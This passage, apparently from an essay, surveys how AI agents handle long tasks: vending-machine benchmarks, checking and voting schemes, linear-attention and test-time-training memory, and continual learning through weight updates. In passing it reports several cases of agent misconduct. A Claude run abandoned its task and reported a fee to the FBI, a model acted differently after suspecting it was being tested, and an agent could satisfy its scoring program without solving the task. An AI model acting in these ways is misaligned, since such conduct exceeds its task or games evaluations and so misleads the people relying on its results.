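*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine, a long job made of easy steps. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. In most experiments it could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save information in a scratchpad, a table of named values and a database with similarity search. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens.

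Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but in its worst run it sold nothing. One of its runs began to go wrong when it tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived. It decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models usually broke down for the same reason. They assumed that goods would be there on the morning of the expected delivery date, but these came later in the day, so checking the inventory again would have solved the problem.

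Backlund and Petersson argue that a lack of memory did not cause these breakdowns. Across nine models, the day the 30,000-token window filled up barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167). Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window was full.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The harness dropped old text only once the window was full, so forgetting could begin only then, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. Some of them may have forgotten an order weeks later. The logs are stronger evidence, because the delivery emails that the agents misread were only a few days old and should still have been in the window. Backlund and Petersson also found that GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. Notes didn't necessarily help either, since Sonnet wrote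 a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one.

The best models no longer break down in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The new version also has better tools for notes and reminders, so we can't credit the models with all the improvement.

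These agents still earn far less than a skilled person could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000 in the year. Poor judgement explains some of the shortfall. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after suspecting that it was taking a test. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trick and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also recalled details of the benchmark's published design, so its problem was probably not a lack of memory.

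Forgetting may matter more in *MerchantBench*, which simulates a year of running an online shop. Problems with orders emerge late, and agents have to go back to earlier decisions. Across eight models, the best set-up tested reached 27.3% of human participants' average net assets.

### Splitting the work and checking the pieces

Hierarchical planning is the usual remedy for accumulated error. A planner agent splits the goal into subtasks and hands each to a subagent, which returns a short result. A test or another agent checks each result before the planner builds on it.

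Splitting a task doesn't by itself raise the chance of success. If the failure rate is constant, twelve one-hour pieces all succeed as often as one twelve-hour task does. *on economics of a s i agents* argues that splitting is harmful if the failure rate falls during a task, because every fresh agent starts at the high early rate. With $k = 0.6$, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes a 12-hour task half the time, but twelve such agents doing one hour's work each would all succeed only 15% of the time. This argument assumes that the failure rate really falls as an agent works. If the rate only appears to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks, an agent loses nothing by starting afresh.

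The gain comes from checking. In the same example, each one-hour piece succeeds 86% of the time. If a check detects every failure and the planner allows three independent attempts at each piece, all twelve pieces succeed 96% of the time. Three attempts at the whole task, with the same check at the end, would succeed 88% of the time, and each failure would waste up to twelve hours of work.

Real checks miss some errors. If an agent gets a step right with probability $p$, the check catches a share $c$ of the wrong answers, and the agent tries again until one passes, the chance that an error gets through is

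$$e = \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.999$, and checking corrects a fraction $c = 0.9$ of its errors, then one step in 10,000 still goes wrong. Checking raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%.

So a lot depends on $c$, which may be low. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they have outside evidence. Tests provide such evidence, but a substantial share of the reported solutions in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming issues, reflect weak tests or leaked answers.

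Even a good test can't catch an error whose effects appear only after the test has run. In the codebase example, a reviewer that runs the login test would approve the longer database timeout, because the build doesn't hang until that night. The reviewer could reject the change if it knew what happened in week one, but then it would be relying on memory.

### A million moves without an error

MAKER, which Meyerson and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits a task as far as possible. It solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

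Each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The software repeats the call and accepts the first answer that is $k$ votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more likely to be wrong. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right answer with probability

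$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 99.8\%$ and no voting, the system would have almost no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 1.5%, and a lead of three raises it to 99%. Very long runs therefore don't require a nearly perfect model. GPT-4.1-mini, which made these moves, is small and far weaker than today's best models.

But the puzzle requires very little memory. The position and the previous move determine the next move, so an agent needs no record of the moves before that. The software passes the position from one call to the next, and the researchers supplied the strategy. A codebase doesn't contain everything an agent needs to know about earlier work, as the failed timeout fix shows. Voting also works only if errors are largely independent. If none of the voters has a record that the longer timeout made the build hang, they may well all vote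 for it.

### Subagents and folded contexts

Web research is easier to split up than most work. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains that in Anthropic's research system, a lead agent analyses the question, decides on a strategy and starts several subagents that search in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* reports that Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed after searching slowly, one step at a time, but the subagents found the answer when the lead agent divided the search among them.

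Much of the gain probably comes from doing more work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A system with several context windows can use more tokens before any of them fills up. Isolating the benefit of the hierarchy would require comparing it with a single agent that uses the same number of tokens and can compact its history.

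Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that a subagent helps more by keeping material out of the lead agent's context than by speeding up the work. A subagent can read fifty files to answer one question, and the lead agent then has to read only the answer. Garg bases this claim on one incident and calls the work exploratory.

A single agent can do something similar with Context-Folding, a method from Sun and colleagues (2025). The model can open a branch for a subtask and close it with a short result, after which the software removes the rest of the branch from the context. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to branch, with penalties for filling the main context and for straying from the subtask. On web research and programming tasks, the trained agent matched or beat ordinary agents while using a context a tenth as large. It also did considerably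 better than agents that summarised their history.

A branch ends when its subtask does, whereas compaction happens whenever the window fills up, often in the middle of a subtask. A good summary is probably easier to write at the end, when the agent knows how the subtask turned out, but the agent still has to guess what later subtasks will need. For example, it might try the longer timeout in one branch, see the build hang, and then fix the login test another way. If it returns only the obvious result, that the test now passes, the failed attempt is lost with the branch. A complete log would preserve the attempt, but the agent would then be using external memory again.

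### Layers of agents

Nijkamp and colleagues combined planning, subagents and checks in their ten-day run at Salesforce, in which agents reproduced a published result on reinforcement learning. Their system has seven levels. The lowest handles tool calls that last seconds, and the highest holds the goal for the week. Each level keeps a short file that summarises the level below. The agent in charge woke up 211 times, and each time it read its files, made decisions and wrote the new state back. It was allowed to read at most forty lines of any log or source file and had to delegate the rest.

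Work starts with the cheapest model that could plausibly do it, and a stronger one reviews the result. After one failure, the worker gets feedback and tries again. After a second, the work goes to a stronger model and, as a last resort, to a person. Only 35 of 438 worker sessions needed the strong model.

A separate reviewer read the plan and the evidence before the system ran an expensive experiment or claimed a result. It saw none of the earlier conversation, so it was less likely to repeat mistakes made there. In 30 reviews it found seven critical problems. In one case it found that an agent could satisfy the program that scored its answers without solving the task.

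Directing workers more closely also helped. Three worker sessions had failed to find out why each step of training a large model took 958 seconds. The agent in charge then listed and ranked six possible causes, and sent new instructions every half hour while one worker tested the causes. The time per step fell to 180 seconds.

Memory was no less important in this system. Nijkamp and colleagues require everything the agent needs to be saved outside its context, including the plan, which a restarted session must reread before it acts. In Anthropic's research system, too, the lead agent saves its plan outside the context window, because the harness would otherwise cut the plan off in a long run. A stored plan is external memory, so the Salesforce run is evidence only that hierarchy works when combined with external memory.

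### What a subagent has to know

A fresh subagent can do as well as an agent with the full history only if its instructions contain everything in that history that affects the subtask. Notes have to meet the same condition.

How much background a subagent needs depends on the work. To look up a company's board members, it needs little more than the company's name. In debugging, each attempt may depend on the results of all the earlier ones. If each of 100 subtasks produces 1,000 tokens that every later one needs, the last subagent needs 99,000 tokens of background, and together the subagents read about five million. Splitting the work then saves little, and one agent with a large window may be simpler and more reliable.

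Details also get lost between levels. If each hand-off preserves a needed detail 95% of the time, the detail survives all six hand-offs in a seven-level hierarchy 74% of the time. Nijkamp and colleagues send warnings and decisions to stop an experiment up the hierarchy in full, because a summary might hide them.

A planner could give most requests in the codebase example to fresh subagents with short instructions, and tests would catch many of their mistakes. But when the login test fails again in week four, the planner has to tell the subagent about the build that hung in week one. By then the planner has handled dozens of other requests, and it can pass on the warning only if it has kept a record and looks for it.

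## What do models with built-in memory add?

An agent can have the right record in its log and never look for it. A network with built-in memory wouldn't need to look, because everything it had read would already have changed how it processes the next token. Some designs store information from earlier input in a fixed-size block of numbers called the state. Others store it in weights that change as the model reads. In both cases, the memory stays the same size however long the agent runs.

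Built-in memory is a new memory architecture in the strong sense, and part of it is already in use. Some of the largest open models of 2026 have a fixed-size state in most of their layers. These layers greatly reduce the computing resources needed for long contexts, but no published test shows that they let an agent complete longer tasks.

### A matrix that every token changes

Ordinary attention keeps a key and a value for every token. Linear attention adds them all into one matrix $S$ instead, and reads from it with the query:

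$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Suppose the key for the database timeout is $(1, 0)$ and its value is the number 5. The model writes $(5, 0)$ into an empty $S$, and a query of $(1, 0)$ returns 5. When the agent raises the timeout to 30, the model adds $(30, 0)$ to $S$. The same query now returns 35 instead of 30. SGLang's *Kimi K3* gives the example of a text where someone lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. A model with this kind of memory would probably retrieve a blend of the two cities.

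The delta rule corrects this by writing only the difference between the new value and what the key retrieves at the moment:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Here $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one. With $\beta_t = 1$, the stored timeout becomes $5 + (30 - 5) = 30$. With $\beta_t = 0.5$ it becomes 17.5.

Overwriting can erase history that an agent may need. If the agent changes the timeout back to 5 seconds, $S$ returns to $(5, 0)$ and keeps no record that the agent tried 30. A trained model might store the failed attempt under a separate key, but the rule doesn't guarantee that. Entries also interfere with each other when their keys overlap. With 30 stored under $(1, 0)$, a query of $(0.5, 0.87)$ for some other setting returns 15, although the model stored nothing under that key.

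Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced, also lets old entries fade. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) gives the full update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top,$$

where the gate $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the text. State-space models such as Mamba 2 likewise fade their state and add new input, but without the delta rule's correction. If the gate is always 0.999, 37% of an entry is left after 1,000 tokens. To keep half of an entry for three weeks, at the 3.75 million tokens a day estimated earlier, the gate would have to average within nine billionths of 1.

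### Weights that learn from the text

In test-time training, the model treats the text it is reading as training data. In the simplest version, it predicts each token, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and changes its weights $W$ to reduce the error $\ell$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, a model with one weight, $w = 1$, multiplies its input by $w$. For an input of 2, the right answer is 6, but the model predicts 2. The squared error is $(2w - 6)^2$, and its gradient at $w = 1$ is $-16$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight rises to 2.6, and the model now predicts 5.2.

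Updating a state can be equivalent to training weights. If the weights are the matrix $S$ and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2$, one gradient step is exactly the delta rule, with $\beta_t$ as the step size. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) derives linear attention from the same scheme by always taking the gradient at the starting weights.

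*Titans* (2025) replaces the matrix with a small neural network, which can store more complicated associations. The network changes most when the text is surprising, meaning that its prediction was far off. *Decision Titan* (2026) explains that the network also has momentum and a forgetting gate. With a momentum of 0.5, the step of 1.6 in the example above would lead to a step of 0.8 at the next token, even if that token were not surprising at all. Attention over a limited window handles the recent text. The memory can give this attention extra context, scale its output, or act as a separate layer.

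*Nested Learning* (2025) introduces Hope, a model that combines a self-modifying version of Titans with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. During a month of continuous work, a block that updated every thousand tokens would change about 113,000 times, and one that updated every million tokens would change about 113 times. The slower block would keep old information longer but learn new information more slowly. *Nested Learning* treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to give up old information to make room for new.

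Tandon and colleagues use a transformer with no separate memory module, and its attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model updates feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network. A second set of these layers stays frozen to preserve what the model learned in training.

The model has to be trained for this. During training it updates itself on each text, and the training process adjusts the starting weights so that these updates help as much as possible. In a small demonstration, a network trained this way without any attention predicted text almost as well as one with full attention. Updating an ordinarily trained network helped only slightly. The model returns to the same starting weights for each new text, so the method by itself doesn't build lasting skill from one job to the next.

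### How much fits in a fixed state?

A model with $b$ bits of state can be in only $2^b$ different states. If a text contains $n$ bits of information and $n$ is larger than $b$, there are more possible texts than states, so some texts must leave the model in the same state. The model will then continue in the same way after each of them and can't reproduce them all. With two bits of state and three bits of text, it can reproduce at most four of the eight possible texts. In general, it can reproduce at most a fraction $2^{b-n}$ of the possible texts, which is less than one in a thousand when the text has ten more bits than the state.

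*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that this limits every model with a fixed-size state. It also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with the transformer's size. The transformer can find where the last few symbols it wrote occur in the original and copy the next one. In experiments, transformers learned to copy more efficiently than fixed-state models and coped better with strings longer than those in training. Pretrained transformers of the time were also far better at copying and retrieving text from their context.

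Today's states are large enough to make the theorem less decisive. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 69 layers of linear attention with 96 heads each. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) counts $d^2 + d$ numbers per head for ordinary linear attention, nearly all of them in the matrix. With $d = 128$, K3's matrices hold

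$$69 \times 96 \times 128^2 \approx 108.5 \text{ million numbers,}$$

or 434 megabytes at four bytes each. That agrees with the 54 megabytes that SGLang reports for each of eight GPUs. A month of an agent's history is about half a gigabyte of text, and logs and code usually compress to a fraction of their size. So by a simple count of bits, the whole month might fit.

Using all those bits is much harder. Two entries in a head interfere unless their keys are perpendicular, and a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys. All the heads together could therefore hold about 850,000 entries without interference, while the month contains 113 million tokens. The model also has to select what to keep before the question arrives, as an agent does when it takes notes.

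### Tests against ordinary attention

For each design, the table lists the largest model that researchers compared with an ordinary transformer. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) contains the most careful comparison of designs without any full attention, and *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a mixture of linear and full attention.

| Design | Size (weights) | Result against ordinary attention |
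|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet | 8 billion | Equal on standard benchmarks, much worse at recalling facts |
| Titans | 760 million | Better at predicting text and finding planted facts, according to its designers |
| Hope | 1.3 billion, trained from scratch | Better at continual learning and long contexts, according to its designers |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | Better at predicting text, much worse at finding planted facts |
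| Kimi Linear, a mixture | 48 billion | Better on knowledge and long-context tests |

The claims about Titans are hard to check. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the model, reports that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens, and matched the linear models closely in size and memory. On an average of 13 standard benchmarks, the best linear model with 8 billion weights scored 68.2% and the best transformer 67.7%. Allen-Zhu also gave the models five sentences stating people's birth years, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and asked for the first person's year. Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the 8-billion linear models scored between 94.9% and 98.2%, and the transformers at least 99.5%. With 2,000 tokens,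 the best of these linear models fell to 68.2%, while both transformers stayed above 97%. With 4,000 tokens, about six pages, the best of these linear models scored 50.2% and the best transformer 94.6%.

A lack of space can't easily explain this, since each layer's memory holds about a million numbers and the task only requires remembering five names and years. Allen-Zhu thinks the linear models are slow to learn how to retain facts while processing other text, which a transformer doesn't have to learn because it keeps every token. Larger linear models did better, and much longer training or better data might close the gap at these lengths.

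The usual test, which asks a model to find a sentence planted in a long text, did not reveal the problem. Two of the same linear models, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, scored 100% on one version at 8,000 tokens, probably because a sentence about a "special magic number" stands out. The facts that matter to an agent often don't stand out, such as a line that changes a timeout among hundreds of similar lines.

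Allen-Zhu also found that an advantage of the delta rule on benchmarks may have little to do with long memory. Gated DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, beat simple gated linear attention at every size. But when Allen-Zhu added small layers that mix each token with the three before it, the two designs came within 0.3 points of each other. The delta rule may mainly have helped the model use the tokens just before each one.

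### Better prediction without exact recall

Tandon and colleagues' results also depend on the test. Their model predicted the text of books better than a transformer with full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens of context, it also read its input 2.7 times as fast as the transformer on an H100, but it found a planted password only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the transformer.

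That 6% suggests that the updated weights kept nothing of the password. The model's attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, or 6.25% of the text. If the passwords were spread evenly, a model that found only those inside its attention window would also score about 6%. The same calculation gives 12.5% for texts of 64,000 tokens and 25% for texts of 32,000, and the model scored 13% and 24%. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which Tandon and colleagues combined with the same 8,000-token attention window, scored about the same.

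Better prediction is also limited evidence of memory, because most of the model's advantage over full attention came from the early part of each text, and some of it was there before the model had made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the model's starting weights are better because they only have to suit the text at hand, while ordinary weights have to suit everything that may come later. Still, the updates must carry something useful, because a model with the same short attention but no updates predicted worse and worse as the text grew.

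An agent with this memory might learn a codebase's style, and perhaps some of a maintainer's intuition about it, yet lose the exact instruction never to call the production database, so it would still need notes. The updates may also be useful alongside full attention. In a smaller model with a context of 8,000 tokens, they improved prediction even when attention covered the whole text. The main obstacle is training time. At that context length, which developers use for most of their training, training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

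### Why large models keep some full attention

Fixed-state models compete with transformers at smaller sizes, but many large efficient models still keep some full attention, as *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) observes. In these hybrid models, linear layers do most of the processing with less compute, while the full-attention layers can look up any earlier token.

The best controlled evidence for hybrids comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose hybrid, Kimi Linear, uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet with a separate gate for each key dimension. They trained it and a full-attention model in the same way. *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid scored 84.3 and the full-attention model 81.3 on RULER, a collection of long-context tests, at 128,000 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning with short questions, the hybrid scored 51.0 and the full-attention model 47.2. The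 hybrid also needed up to 75% less cache and, at a context of a million tokens, generated up to six times as many tokens per second.

A few full-attention layers don't guarantee good recall, however. Tandon and colleagues tested a model with one full-attention layer for every five that attended only to the last 8,000 tokens. It found the password 21% of the time at 128,000 tokens. Those other layers had no recurrent state, so the result is weak evidence about Kimi Linear's mixture, but it shows that a hybrid's design and training matter.

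Kimi K3 is a much larger version of Kimi Linear, with 69 linear attention layers and 24 full attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has almost the same proportions, with 69 layers of Gated DeltaNet and 23 of full attention, according to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. Qwen models have used this mixture since Qwen3.5. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes an early preview of Qwen4 that keeps the linear layers and pairs them with sparse attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models, so some of those may be hybrids too.

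None of these large models relies on Titans, Hope or end-to-end test-time training, whose weights change in a more complicated way.

### Longer tasks or only cheaper tokens?

The reduction in memory use is well established. By SGLang's calculation, K3's cache would take up 105 gigabytes per GPU at a million tokens if every layer used full attention, while the hybrid design needs 27 gigabytes plus the small fixed state. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, also describes the change to K3's attention as an efficiency measure. But the full-attention layers still add 27 kilobytes per token, so a month's history would need about three terabytes on each GPU. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no recurrent layers and needs only about 5 kilobytes per token, so linear attention is one of several ways to shrink the cache.

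K3 also does well on long tasks. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that it scored 42.0% on SWE-Marathon, compared with 35.0% for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot, K3's developer, also gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up GPU programs, and K3 performed about as well as Fable 5. These results show that a hybrid can work for a long time, but they don't isolate the effect of its layers, because the models also differ in size, data and training. Nobody has published a comparison on such tasks between K3 and an otherwise identical model that uses full attention in every layer.

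In practice, the state also may not extend an agent's memory much today, because it is computed from the text in the context window. When the harness replaces that text with a summary, the model computes a new state from the new prompt, and whatever the old state held about the removed text is lost. K3 has a window of a million tokens, like many models without linear layers. Fox and colleagues' complete log more than doubled K3's NetHack score, so K3's built-in memory evidently didn't make external memory unnecessary.

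A model with only fixed-state layers could avoid this, because its memory would never overflow and the harness would never have to compact it. But such models lost a birth year within a few pages. Hybrids recall such facts better because they keep a growing cache, but that cache eventually reaches a limit.

Linear layers could still lengthen horizons indirectly by reducing the compute needed to train on long tasks. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained K3 with reinforcement learning on agent runs of up to a million tokens. Training on long histories also helped Froger and colleagues' smaller model a great deal. If linear layers let developers train on much longer histories, agents may well become more reliable over long runs, but the lasting improvement would come from training before release, not from information stored in the state.

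## Must a long-running agent learn by changing its weights?

Training before release can prepare an agent for long jobs in general, but not for a codebase its developers have never seen, so the agent has to learn about that codebase while it works. If its weights stay fixed, it can keep what it learns only as text, in the context window or in an external store. Researchers disagree about whether text is enough.

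### An employee who is always new

The best-known argument that agents need more than text to learn is Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, had spent many hours trying to get language models to do routine work for the show. They were often decent from the start, but they never improved. A human assistant gets better by noticing mistakes and picking up small efficiencies, whereas a user can only rewrite a model's instructions.

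Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letter. When a student plays a wrong note, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong for the next student. Nobody will play well from reading the letter alone, however good it becomes.

Patel also describes a coding agent that undid an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. This failure resembles the forgotten timeout fix in the codebase example, and a better record would have prevented it. The saxophone example is a stronger argument for changing weights, because no record would help there.

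Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models learn from what people have written and not from the results of their own actions. In his view, an agent that learned continually from experience would need no separate training phase. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has named continual learning as one of the abilities that today's systems lack, but he expects large pretrained models to remain part of the solution.

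An agent needs new weights only if some skill can't be written down but can be learned by training on the amount of experience one job provides.

### More context and broader training

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that this is more a systems problem than a learning problem. He argues that if developers give a strong reasoning model the documents, messages and feedback an employee would see, its behaviour will look like continual learning, and that it doesn't matter whether the model learns the way people do.

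Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the related argument to Patel in February 2026 that broad training already gives a model most of the skill a person would pick up on the job, and that the context window can supply the rest. A model can read a million tokens about a new project far faster than a person could. He regarded lengthening the window as mainly an engineering problem. But Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he thought there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

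By then Patel's view had also changed somewhat. In the 2025 essay, Patel predicted that the value of AI would jump suddenly once somebody solved continual learning. That December, Patel expected gradual progress instead, with early versions of continual learning soon and human-level learning on the job perhaps five to ten years away.

In a ten-day run at Salesforce by Nijkamp and colleagues, lessons written down early changed what the agents did later. They call this accumulation, not learning, and propose it as the baseline for judging weight updates. They challenge anyone who wants to update weights to show that the agent then keeps more of a long project than it would by writing things down.

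Some benchmark results support keeping an agent's weights fixed. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has 301 tasks across six kinds of work, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks, and earlier tasks help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places with plain in-context learning, meaning that their earlier work was kept in the context. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* concludes that this approach beats dedicated memory products. But Sonnet's average reward was only 0.196. The leading entries are also commercial models that outsiders can't freely retrain, so the ranking can't show whether changing their weights would have worked better.

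Another case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in a harness that lets the model carry its own notes forward. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Its weights don't change in response to the test games, although one of its submissions used weights improved by earlier reinforcement learning. An agent that carries trained weights from game to game scored 63.1% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. An agent can clearly learn an unfamiliar game with fixed weights, but we can't tell which way of learning is better, because these agents used different models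 and partly different games.

### Why new training damages old knowledge

The main technical obstacle to changing the weights is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on one can make it worse at others.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it has learned to give the correct output, 2, for the input $(1, 1)$. It is then trained on a new example, in which $(1, 0)$ should give 3. Only $w_1$ affects this output, so training raises $w_1$ to 3. The network now gets the new case right but outputs 4 for the old one, because training on the new example alone did not penalise that error.

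The same happens in large models. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not seen in training. After ordinary fine-tuning on both languages, the model translated at least one of them worse than a model that had only seen the material in its context. In-context learning also got worse when the languages came one after the other.

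Fine-tuning can also hurt a skill it is meant to improve. After supervised fine-tuning for mathematical reasoning, the score of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 49.8% to 47.3% on one competition and from 25.7% to 22.9% on another, but rose by 1.6 points on a third.

### Protecting what the model already knows

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the tiny network, training on both cases leads to $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, which gives 2 for the old input and 3 for the new one. So the network could store both facts, but it had to be trained on both to reach the right weights. For a large model, the difficulty is choosing what to replay. An agent can replay its own history, but not all of its original training data.

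Another protection is to change only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large matrix of weights $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 128, $B$ and $A$ together contain about one million, a sixteenth as many. The pair is called an adapter, and removing it restores the original model exactly. But while it is active it affects every answer, and Behrouz and colleagues warn that repeated updates of this kind often cause catastrophic forgetting too.

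A third method trains the model to behave as if it still had a certain text in its context. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the text $c$ and a question $x$. Another, the student, sees only the question. Training then reduces the difference between their predictions:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\Vert\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

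Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This training method is called context distillation. The student learns how the text should change its answers, which is more useful than learning to recite it. But it learns this only for the questions used in training. If none of them are about the database timeout, the student may learn nothing about it.

### Google's sleep phase

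Google combined several of these ideas in a method it announced on 27 October 2026. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents it as a way for deployed models to learn new facts while limiting forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in September 2025.

Their model alternates between a waking phase, in which it handles new input, and a sleeping phase, in which it receives little or none. It builds on Hope, whose memory blocks update at different rates. A fast block may lose what it holds when it updates, so the model first computes the new weights without applying them. It then adds a small low-rank set of weights to the next, slower block and trains only this set, so that the model after the update behaves like the model before it. The model applies the update after this training. The older weights in the slower block stay frozen, which protects what they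 hold.

The model grows in the process, or gradually activates capacity that its designers reserved. If it slept after every million tokens, it would have to store about 113 of these additions in a month of continuous work. It can clear the additions in a faster block after transferring their content to a slower one, but it can't do this for the slowest block.

The other half of sleep is "dreaming", in which the model writes its own training examples. It trains a separate copy of itself on each promising example and learns to produce more examples like the ones that improved the copy. Anthropic uses the same word for something different, the offline review of notes.

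Behrouz and colleagues measured how well a model could answer questions about passages it had trained on but could no longer see.

| Training | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that generates its own examples | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

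Fine-tuning on the text alone hardly helped. Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which presents the same facts in many forms. The model still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and a model with the right passage in its context window would probably do much better. Weights are therefore a poor place to store an instruction like the ban on calling the production database.

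Sleep did better at preserving skills. With three levels of consolidation, the model learned the two languages in sequence and translated both nearly as well as when it learned each alone. On the three mathematics competitions, a model with eight billion weights gained 5.4, 0.9 and 3.7 points. Adding new weights accounted for only about one point on each, so most of the gain came from other parts of the training.

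Behrouz and colleagues used small models, with at most about eight billion weights, and didn't test an agent on a long job. The near-perfect result at 10 million tokens comes from BABILong, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts hidden in a long text. We therefore don't know whether a month of sleeping and waking would turn an agent into an experienced maintainer.

### Notes and weights on the same puzzles

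A direct comparison of notes and weights needs tasks that return in slightly different form and new tasks that reward general skill. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built such a test in *Continual-ARC* from visual puzzles, each with a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The agent meets each of 25 rules eight times, with new grids every time. The rules appear in bursts separated by gaps.

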